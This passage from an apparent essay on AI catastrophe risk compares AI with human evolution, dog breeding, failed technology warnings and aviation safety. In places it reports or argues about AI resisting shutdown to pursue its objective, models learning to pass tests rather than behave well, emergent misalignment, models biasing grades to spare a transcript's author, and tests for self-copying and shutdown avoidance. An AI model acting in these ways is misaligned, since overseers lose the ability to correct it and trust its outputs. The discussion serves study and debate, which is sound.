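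These replies defend the use of the word "intelligence" but don't show that intelligence is what gave humans their power. The extinctions are better evidence on that question. The people who hunted giant kangaroos and mammoths had no farms, writing or states, so a species can do terrible damage to others without modern institutions. But these hunters had spears, fire and the knowledge of earlier generations, so the extinctions don't show that a better brain would have been enough without culture.

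If humans came to dominate other species because they accumulate culture, AI appears to share that advantage. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It takes 20 or 30 years to raise and educate a human expert, but a company can copy a trained model in minutes. One reader of the essay on chimpanzees objects that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, so AI could surpass humans only in speed. That may be true, but a large enough difference in speed could matter as much as a difference in kind.

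A more serious disanalogy is that people can use AI, whereas gorillas never got to use human tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. They admit chess is an exception, because a human paired with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

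Narayanan and Kapoor also split the feared sequence into two steps. First AI becomes more capable and so gains power, and then people lose control of it. In their view, people who fear catastrophe have given up on preventing the first step and try to make sure that a powerful AI would have good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power, through the restricted access and automatic shutdown they recommend. Gorillas had no way to restrict early humans like this. If these controls work, this difference between the two cases is critical in Bartha's sense, because it breaks the link between ability and power that the precedent depends on.

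### Why a stronger species spares a weaker one

One optimist in the 2023 study objected that people have not exterminated cockroaches, and most people have never tried. Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. Russell would say that such species survive "only because we deign to allow it", and that people have already wiped out many others.

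Cockroaches have survived alongside humans partly because they breed quickly and because killing every one would take enormous effort for little benefit. The animals that died out were mostly large, slow to breed and worth hunting. Humans also breed slowly, and they occupy land and use energy that an AI might want for something else. In these respects people are more like mammoths than cockroaches, although people, unlike mammoths, could see what was happening and organize against it.

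Stronger animals sometimes hold back because fighting is expensive. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used what is now known as the Hawk-Dove game to explain why rivals such as stags often settle a contest without serious violence. Two equal rivals meet over a resource worth *V*. Hawks always fight, Doves always give way, and losing a fight costs *C*. If *C* is greater than *V*, the population settles at a point where

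share of Hawks = *V* / *C*.

In the Hawk-Dove model, when an injury does ten times as much harm as the resource does good, only a tenth of the population will be Hawks. A reader of the essay on chimpanzees cites this as a reason to doubt that the smarter side always wins everything.

Players in this game show restraint only if the harm from losing a fight, *C*, is greater than the value of the prize, *V*. If *C* falls below *V*, everyone does better as a Hawk. A mammoth could kill a hunter, but mammoths could not make hunting too dangerous for humans in general. The game therefore offers people some reassurance while they could do an AI serious harm, for example by refusing to run the power stations it needs, but much less if machines can do that work.

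Mountain gorillas recovered because enough people cared about them to pay for guards and protected land. If an AI became much more powerful than humans, much would depend on whether it cared about humans in this way. People who fear AI catastrophe have a separate argument, based on evolution, that it might not.

### Natural selection as a model of AI training

In the gorilla comparison, AI takes the place of humans and humans take the place of gorillas. In the argument about goals, AI again takes the place of humans, but AI developers take the place of natural selection. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes this second structure using a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An outer procedure, the learning algorithm, repeatedly edits an inner one, the player, so that it plays better. In human evolution, natural selection was the outer procedure and the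 brain was the inner one.

Natural selection favored genes that left more copies of themselves, yet it produced people who use condoms. The tastes it produced would have been hard to predict too. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who have studied human evolution closely and expect people to like fatty, sweet and salty food. As *And it was surprisingly good* explains, bear fat with honey and salt fits that description, and the aliens would have had no reason to predict ice cream. Developers might likewise know exactly how they trained an AI and still not know what it would want.

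#### Pope's critique

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that human evolution offers almost no guidance about AI training. His essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* first addresses the fear of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this often point out that human abilities grew very quickly on an evolutionary timescale.

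Pope explains that explosion by comparing how fast brains learn with how fast genes change. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the genes slightly once. In most species, nearly all this learning disappears when the animal dies. Once humans could pass some of it on through culture, they no longer had to wait for genetic change to progress. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learned survived them, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

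AI developers don't waste learning on the scale that evolution does. They put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than starting millions of separate learners and deleting each one, so there is no comparable amount of lost learning for a new technique to recover. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because its owners fit landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers could learn almost nothing from its safety record. He accepts that AI progress could still speed up suddenly, especially if AI does AI research, but expects that process to be less abrupt and easier to study in advance.

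Pope also rejects the lesson about goals. In the usual account, natural selection trained humans on the savanna, and they then behaved in ways it hadn't favored once they had condoms and ice cream. Pope argues that each person's brain learns afresh from the rewards around it, so a modern human is more like a new model trained on different data than an old model in a new setting. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that natural selection couldn't discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalize an AI for behavior they don't want.

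The concerned reply that evolution is still the only known case of an outer procedure producing general intelligence. A character in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* makes this defense and says the differences between evolution and gradient descent don't affect the lesson. But the only known example may still be a poor guide to AI. Pope offers a specific explanation of why human abilities took off, and if it is right, AI training lacks what caused that takeoff. His argument about goals is less complete. Natural selection acted on how creatures behaved, and several different sets of desires could have produced the same behavior. Training an AI on its behavior leaves the same uncertainty about its goals, and developers can penalize only what they notice, in situations they have thought to create.

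#### The same difference, read both ways

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent is very different from natural selection, but they think the differences make matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, starts with the human genome, whose 3 billion DNA letters hold about 750 megabytes of data, much of it repetitive, and have to guide the building of a whole brain. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about a thousand times as much space when stored at two bytes each.

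Human ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. The genome had no room for complete instructions on faking friendship, so natural selection often produced the simpler solution, people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent can instill vast numbers of separate patterns, so it could produce a system that behaves like a friend in each familiar situation without caring about anyone. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, expect better control because gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Both arguments are plausible. More direct control should make it easier for developers to get the behavior they test for, but that behavior may then be weaker evidence of the system's motives.

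Learning from human text raises a similar problem for the comparison with evolution, because a model trained on millions of books contains far more information about what people value than any genome could. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model can predict what friendly people will say without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. This shows that a model can learn what people value without sharing those values, but not that training can't make it share them.

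#### Dogs

Optimists who stress that people choose what AI learns consider dogs a better comparison than early humans. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* observes that breeders, like AI developers, decide which behavior to reward. Over some ten thousand years of living with humans, dogs developed lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

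The essay argues that developers have two further advantages over breeders. They can correct a model directly instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, and the model can represent ideas that no dog's genome contains, such as "what people would want from a companion". Training can also connect these ideas to behavior. For example, developers have trained models to recognize when a distressed user has an irrational belief and to question it gently.

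But the same models sometimes encourage the delusion, because companies also train them to be pleasant to use. People choose what to reward in AI, and they can choose badly, especially when they are selling a product. It is also unclear whether a dog's loyalty would be safe in a much more powerful creature. The essay gives the hypothetical example of superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with owners more devoted to playing with them.

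People in this debate have proposed natural selection, dog breeding and a child's learning as rival models of AI training, and each captures something about it. Breeders choose what to reward but can't adjust a dog's brain directly. Rewards do adjust a child's brain in fine detail, but parents only partly control them. The essay concludes that analogies are no substitute for studying how trained models behave.

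### Whether trained values carry over

Researchers can test part of the dispute by training a model in one kind of situation and watching it in another. If the analogy with natural selection is a good guide, the model should often behave well where it was trained and unpredictably elsewhere.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports such experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehavior on that test fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the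 test improved its score on the test but not its results on separate audits.

The success of the advice training is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the evolution argument, in which training for good behavior has no predictable effect on what a system does elsewhere. But the direct training produced roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, a model that had learned to pass the test. How developers train for good behavior seems to matter a great deal, and they could not have predicted from the history of natural selection which method would work.

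Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In December 2026 the company's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Researchers have also found the opposite problem, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. People don't usually change their whole personality in response to a few recent rewards, so emergent misalignment also counts against comparing AI training to a child's learning.

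These results concern systems that people can still inspect and retrain. People who fear catastrophe worry most about an AI that could take control for the first time. Developers can imitate that situation in a test but can't safely create it. Kutasov and colleagues give some reason to hope that good behavior could extend that far, though Lindsey's assessment gives a reason not to count on it yet.

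### Independent agents or tools

The history of humans and other animals supports the claim that one species can gain control over others without being stronger or hostile. It also shows that the others may die out as a side effect. Some combination of intelligence and accumulated knowledge gave humans this power, and AI could have both. This history gives much less support to Ngo's least certain premise, that AI will be an independent agent with large-scale goals.

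Every animal in the comparison was already an agent. Human ancestors were trying to stay alive and raise young long before they were clever, and intelligence made them better at it. Ngo acknowledges that humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence. Developers train language models in a different order, first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. Because the drives came before intelligence in human evolution, that history can't show that intelligence would produce them.

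Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun both argue that AI will have no urge to dominate or survive unless people build one in. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, notes that natural selection is the obvious reason to expect aliens to be power-hungry, which leaves the question of why a machine with a different origin would resemble them. Russell replies that no such instinct is necessary. A machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective afterwards. This is a good answer for machines that pursue an objective by whatever means they can find, but it doesn't establish that capable AI has to be like that. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* similarly argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things.

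The reviewer has since pointed to an Anthropic experiment whose results may be an early sign of wants. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time. When told instead that a positive grade would lead to the punishment, they gave positive grades 3 percent of the time. Something other than the transcripts' quality evidently affected the grades. The models may have wanted to spare the author, or may have been imitating the many people in their training data who would.

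AI could also become more independent because people find independent systems useful. Companies already sell agents that write software on their own, and in 2026 models from several developers broke into real organizations' computers during security tests. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that firms will be tempted to hand AI larger tasks from start to finish, but they expect most to hold back because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

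Most of today's AI agents work for hours or days on a task a person gave them. An AI would need goals that last beyond any one task and concern the world at large to play the role of humans in the gorilla comparison. Developers might create such an AI deliberately, or training might produce one by accident, but nobody can estimate how likely either is from the history of apes and mammoths.

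## Warnings of technological disaster that did not come true

Optimists can also point to people's warnings about their own inventions. For well over a century, people have predicted that some new technology would bring ruin, and humanity has survived every time. If nearly all such warnings turn out to be wrong, there seems to be little reason to believe a new one about AI.

### The argument from failed warnings

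Marc Andreessen brought this argument to a wide audience. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported on a manifesto in which he compared the fear of AI to a "moral panic". Later that month, according to Fortune, he told an interviewer that every era has its own hysteria, and mentioned the Salem witch trials, the rise of Nazism and the Communist revolution in Russia. None of these was a prediction about a technology, so they give the argument little support.

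The Pessimists Archive is an online collection of old newspaper articles expressing alarm about new technology. A guest essay in Daily Maverick, whose author learned of the collection from Marc Andreessen, describes articles about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, and about AI as far back as the 1950s. Steven Pinker also cites past fears about technology in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, including the fear that computers would fail in 2000.

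Instead of citing journalists who feared the typewriter, optimists can make a stronger argument by citing warnings that experts took seriously. Some of those warnings were urgent and described a plausible mechanism, yet no catastrophe followed. We should therefore expect persuasive warnings about some harmless technologies, so a persuasive warning about AI is only limited evidence of danger.

How much a warning should raise a forecaster's estimate depends on how often experts give false warnings. Suppose experts warn about every technology that would cause a global catastrophe and about one in five of those that would not. A warning then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five, so a forecaster who started at 0.1 percent would move to about 0.5 percent. For the warning alone to raise the estimate to 20 percent, experts would have to warn about only one in 250 of the technologies that would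 not cause a catastrophe.

### Four alarms

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, and war or bad government contributed heavily to several of them. World population has more than doubled since then, and the average person has more to eat.

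Ehrlich had badly underestimated how much farming could improve. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug and his colleagues had developed short, sturdy wheat that could carry much more grain, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Birth rates later fell across most of the world too. Ehrlich's book did not lead to the new wheat, which was already in the ground when he published, but the research had been funded partly because other people feared hunger. Borlaug himself thought the danger was real, and said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the new crops had won humanity a breathing space of about three decades.

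The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, began with programmers who saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year. Many programs would therefore read 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, publicized the problem in a 1993 article, "Doomsday 2000", and by 1999 some people expected blackouts and bank failures. Governments and companies spent, by most estimates, several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

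The Y2K bug was real, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, that failed to fix it gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. But countries that spent far less on repairs, such as Italy and Russia, also avoided serious trouble. This is partly because they relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had corrected. Their experience still suggests that the worst predictions were exaggerated and that some of the money was wasted.

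In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Berg had already put off his own plan to insert DNA from a monkey tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

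No epidemic followed. In 1979 researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself, and the US government relaxed its rules. The danger from these experiments was evidently much smaller than some biologists had feared. But Berg and his colleagues had said that nobody knew how large the risk was and had asked for time to find out, without ever predicting a disaster.

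The engineer Eric Drexler described a more extreme danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, molecule-sized machines that could build copies of themselves from ordinary materials. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become about 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days, the machines would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of material first. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, cited this danger in 2000 when he called on scientists to give up some lines of research. Nobody has built such machines. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that they were impossible, and Drexler later said that manufacturing at the molecular scale would not require machines that copy themselves.

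The four warnings failed for reasons that bear differently on AI, a difference that a simple tally of failed warnings would miss. Ehrlich's mistake is a reason to distrust anyone who says that people can do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The absence of Drexler's machines shows at most that he was wrong about what engineers would soon build. It is not evidence about how dangerous the machines would be. The same is true of most warnings about AI since the 1950s, because the machines they described did not exist either.

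### Warnings that came true

A collection of failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail, because it leaves out the ones that came true. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, describes hazards that people recognized long before anyone did enough about them, including asbestos and CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A second volume, published in 2013, added leaded petrol.

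Governments took a long time to act on some warnings. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in the 1920s that lead from car exhausts would slowly poison the public. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Some countries soon restricted spray cans, but governments did not agree on international limits until 1987.

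The agency's editors also wanted examples of the opposite mistake, in which regulators acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. While preparing the first volume, they asked industry representatives for cases but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm and sorted them as follows.

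| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

An earlier journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, also reports four false alarms in 88 cases, or less than 5 percent. But it counts a case as a false alarm only if regulators acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

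The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental campaigners, objected to this definition in an article published by Cambridge Network. Its main complaint is fair, because a warning can be false and do harm without any regulator acting on it. For example, large studies found no link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, but the scare led some parents to refuse it and left their children exposed to these dangerous diseases. The group was wrong, however, to say that the review listed the link as unsettled.

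If every unregulated and every unsettled case were a false alarm, the total would rise from four to 47, or 53 percent of the list. This is an upper limit, since some of those hazards may yet turn out to be real. Even so, 28 of the 88 warnings that critics had dismissed were correct. The list began as a collection of alleged mistakes and isn't a fair sample of all warnings, so neither figure shows how often warnings in general are right or wrong. The list does show that people who collect false alarms often include real dangers.

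Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, is the most useful of the four false alarms for thinking about precedents. It caused bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the process that causes the cancer in rats does not seem to occur in humans. Researchers found this critical difference by studying how the cancer develops, and they could not have found it by counting earlier food scares.

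Optimists can accept all this and make the narrower claim that predictions of global ruin have always failed, even if warnings about ordinary hazards are often right. Most of the 88 warnings were about particular products or pollutants, and hardly any were about the end of civilization. The 88 do not include the alarms about famine, Y2K, recombinant DNA or tiny machines.

### Disasters that people prevented

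Some warnings look false because people acted on them. After 1987, governments phased out CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Critics had listed ozone depletion as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real risk. According to PreventionWeb, five of the stories in the 2013 volume show the benefits of responding quickly.

Successful prevention can hide a large number of correct warnings. The share of warnings that end in disaster is

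share that are correct × share of real dangers that people fail to prevent.

If half of all warnings are correct and people prevent nine in ten of the real dangers, disaster follows only 5 percent of warnings. Someone who looked only at the outcomes might conclude that 95 percent of the warnings were mistaken.

If people prevented some of the predicted disasters, that weakens the claim that the warnings were foolish, but it gives optimists a different reason for confidence. They predict that an AI catastrophe won't happen, and past success in preventing disasters supports that prediction just as well as false alarms do. The difference matters for policy because if the past dangers were imaginary, people can relax about AI, whereas if people worked hard to prevent them, the record is reassuring only if people work hard again.

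The conditions that helped people avert past disasters may also be missing for AI. Programmers knew when the Y2K fault would occur and how to repair it. British scientists announced the ozone hole in 1985, when there was still time to act, and chemical companies could make substitutes for CFCs. Nobody knows when AI might become able to overpower humanity, and researchers haven't agreed on a reliable way to prevent that.

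### Whether survival is evidence of safety

A list of warnings that came true can never include a prediction of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the record of survival misleading. Their main example is an enormous volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia some 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people.

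Let *P* be the probability that such an eruption occurs in a given period, and *Q* the probability that humans survive it. Only survivors can look back, and the probability that they find an eruption in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If an eruption had a 50 percent chance of happening and humanity had a 10 percent chance of surviving it, then only 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent, of the histories with survivors would include an eruption. Survivors who relied on their own history would therefore estimate the probability at 9 percent, when the real one was 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls toward zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate for an event that would certainly kill everyone. They write mainly about natural hazards, but the argument seems to apply to inventions too, because nobody could look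 back on one that had wiped out humanity.

Before physicists built the largest particle colliders, some people feared that the collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions all the time, and that the Earth and Moon have survived them for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we could not have found ourselves on a destroyed planet. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this difficulty. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that they happen less than once in a billion years.

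Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that people can treat the Earth's long survival directly as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. In the paper's example, Jack lives on Earth and Jill watches it safely from Mars. Jill would conclude from the Earth's survival that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack could not have seen the Earth destroyed, but he knows the same facts about its history as Jill does, so he should draw the same conclusion. Thomas thinks that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

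Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5. Survivors will usually have seen fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But a long period of survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so it is a mistake to correct only for the first.

The same reasoning works for technology. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that all inventions carry no risk of extinction or that each carries a 10 percent risk. If the risk were 10 percent, the chance of surviving 50 inventions would be about 0.5 percent. After humanity survived 50 inventions, Jill would therefore think there was about a 0.5 percent chance that the risk was 10 percent, and so should anyone on Earth. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also rejects the effect, though its author claims to be extremely uncertain.

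Thomas's answer depends partly on disputed questions about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, but it is still the more convincing of the two, because it is hard to see why moving to Mars should change anyone's estimate. People who fear AI therefore can't dismiss the record merely because nobody would be left to record an extinction. The record is also evidence about lesser disasters, which would have left many witnesses. No invention has yet killed half of humanity, although a nuclear war might have.

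### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom gives a different reason for caution in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls do some good and some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls, none of them black, but it can't uninvent a technology once it has drawn it.

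Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, for example by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A single angry person could then have destroyed a city. Nuclear weapons turned out to need scarce materials and large industrial plants, but nobody could be sure of that before physicists had done the research. On this view, humanity survived partly by luck.

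Suppose one invention in 1,000 causes disaster. The chance that 100 inventions in a row would be harmless is about 90 percent, so a record of 100 harmless inventions would hardly help anyone tell this world from one where no invention causes disaster. Over the next 1,000 inventions, however, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 percent. A rate too low for the record to rule out can therefore still make disaster likely in the long run.

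The urn analogy gives no reason to think AI is a black ball. If AI were an ordinary draw from an urn with one black ball in 1,000, the risk would be 0.1 percent, close to the optimists' median estimate of 0.12 percent. A much higher estimate requires evidence about AI in particular.

### How the count determines the answer

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula in the eighteenth century for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It is called the rule of succession. Laplace assumed at the outset that every possible rate *p*, from 0 to 100 percent, was equally likely. After *n* technologies without an extinction, each rate counts in proportion to (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is the probability that it would have produced this record. The average of the rates, weighted in this way, is

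∫*p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This average is the chance that the next technology causes extinction.

| Harmless technologies so far | Chance that the next one causes extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 831 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 12 million | 0.000008% |

The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as one technology. A forecaster who compares AI only with farming, the steam engine and electricity has three cases and gets the concerned group's median of 20 percent. A forecaster needs 831 cases to get the optimists' median. The United States has granted more than 12 million patents for inventions, and counting each one brings the risk close to zero. A forecaster who counts only machines able to outthink people has no cases and gets 50 percent. The forecasters in the 2023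 study did not make their estimates this way, but the table shows how easily the choice of cases can produce either group's median.

An estimate of extinction risk based on how long humans have survived depends on which years are counted. After *n* safe years, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of extinction in the next *m* years at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which makes the chance of extinction by 2100 about 0.04 percent. If only the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons count, because humans could not have destroyed themselves before then, the chance is 47 percent.

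Laplace's starting assumption is also hard to defend. It implies that, before seeing any evidence, people should expect half of all inventions to wipe out humanity. A more sensible person might start with an expected rate of one in 1,000 and give it about as much weight as evidence from 1,000 cases. After 100 harmless technologies, that person's estimate would fall only from 0.1 percent to about 0.09 percent. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on the starting belief, which has to come from some view of how technologies could kill everyone.

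### Evidence and the cost of false alarms

Optimists can fairly reply that none of these criticisms of the record is evidence that AI is dangerous. The anthropic shadow and the urn apply equally to a new kind of battery. If they were enough to justify alarm, they would justify it about every invention, so anyone who warns about AI still has to give reasons specific to AI.

Optimists in the 2023 study distrusted long theoretical arguments, but Rosenberg and colleagues report that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change the optimists' estimates. One of the questions expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned participants agreed that they would worry less if nobody found such abilities by then. Berg's colleagues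 similarly settled much of their dispute by testing the bacteria on mice.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) that waiting for danger to appear is like buying a fire extinguisher after the house has caught fire. They may be right about the timing, since safety methods could take longer to develop than the AI. But people buy fire extinguishers because they know houses burn down fairly often. The comparison assumes a similar level of risk from AI, which optimists dispute.

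False alarms can also lead to deaths. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes Andreessen's belief that AI can save lives "if we let it", by preventing deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. If he is right, delaying AI because of an imaginary danger would let some of those people die. The fear of overpopulation, which Ehrlich had helped spread, harmed people much more directly. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, the government sterilized more than six million men in a single year, many under pressure or by force.

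The American campaign against swine flu in 1976 shows how hard it is to judge a precaution by its result. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign after vaccinating about 40 million people, because the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of a rare nerve disease. By then doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal.

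Hansen and Tickner think it is far from obvious that the decision to vaccinate was wrong at the time. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion and about 33,000 lives. Counting only money, and assuming the vaccine would prevent the entire loss, spending $135 million to avoid another such pandemic makes sense if its probability is above about 3.5 percent. That threshold falls when the lives at stake are included and rises with the vaccine's side effects and the lawsuits that followed.

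A person can therefore think a warning is probably false and still want to act on it. One of the optimists in the 2023 study wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent. Andreessen would probably disagree, because he expects precautions to delay enormous benefits. Their dispute is partly about how much harm particular precautions would do, and counting past false alarms can't settle that.

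In 1976, one of the government's vaccine advisers suggested the cheaper plan of making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the federal disease agency and a few others rejected the idea because distributing the vaccine would take so long that many people might fall ill first. People who want to prepare for dangerous AI but delay burdensome restrictions face the same difficulty, because their plan works only if the first clear signs of danger appear early enough to respond.

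## What aircraft, reactors and nuclear weapons show about learning from failure

Waiting for clear signs of danger works only if people survive the first failures and can find out what caused them. Commercial aviation met both conditions. Many people died in its early years, but it became very safe through experience, and optimists often expect the same of AI. The history of reactors and nuclear weapons is less comforting, and the two sides draw different lessons from it.

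### How flying became safe

Fatal accidents fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959, when airlines were just starting to use jets, to fewer than five ten years later, according to Boeing figures in Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts three fatal jet accidents in about 35 million flights in 2025, or 0.09 per million. The count omits the Air India crash that killed 260 people that June, because investigators had not yet settled its cause, but including it would raise the rate only to 0.11.

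The risk to each passenger has also fallen for half a century. Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, told MIT News that it had been halving every decade.

| Period | Boardings for each passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The last figure comes from a later study that MIT News also described. The risk fell by a factor of 39 between the first period and the last.

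Much of this came from investigating crashes, and the early investigations did not always go well. The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean. Nobody knew why, so engineers reinforced about 60 parts they thought might have caused it, and the Comet was flying again by March. On April 8 another broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board.

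Engineers then put a Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as happens on every flight. Plane & Pilot's *The Mystery* reports that the fuselage burst after just over 3,000 cycles because the metal had weakened with use, especially around the squarish windows. The first repair had failed because it was based on guesses, whereas the second worked because engineers could reproduce the failure on the ground with nobody aboard.

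Other crashes changed the system around the aircraft. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the collision a catalyst for changes to air traffic control. The collision also led to the creation of a federal aviation agency. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach Washington. ALPA's *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025) credits the investigation with clearer approach procedures and mandatory devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Flight Safety Foundation traces the same devices to several earlier crashes, including one in the Everglades that happened while the crew was busy with a landing-gear problem and killed 112 people.

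Six weeks before Flight 514 crashed, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. After the crash, the US government set up a confidential system for pilots to report hazards, so that the industry could learn from near misses as well as crashes.

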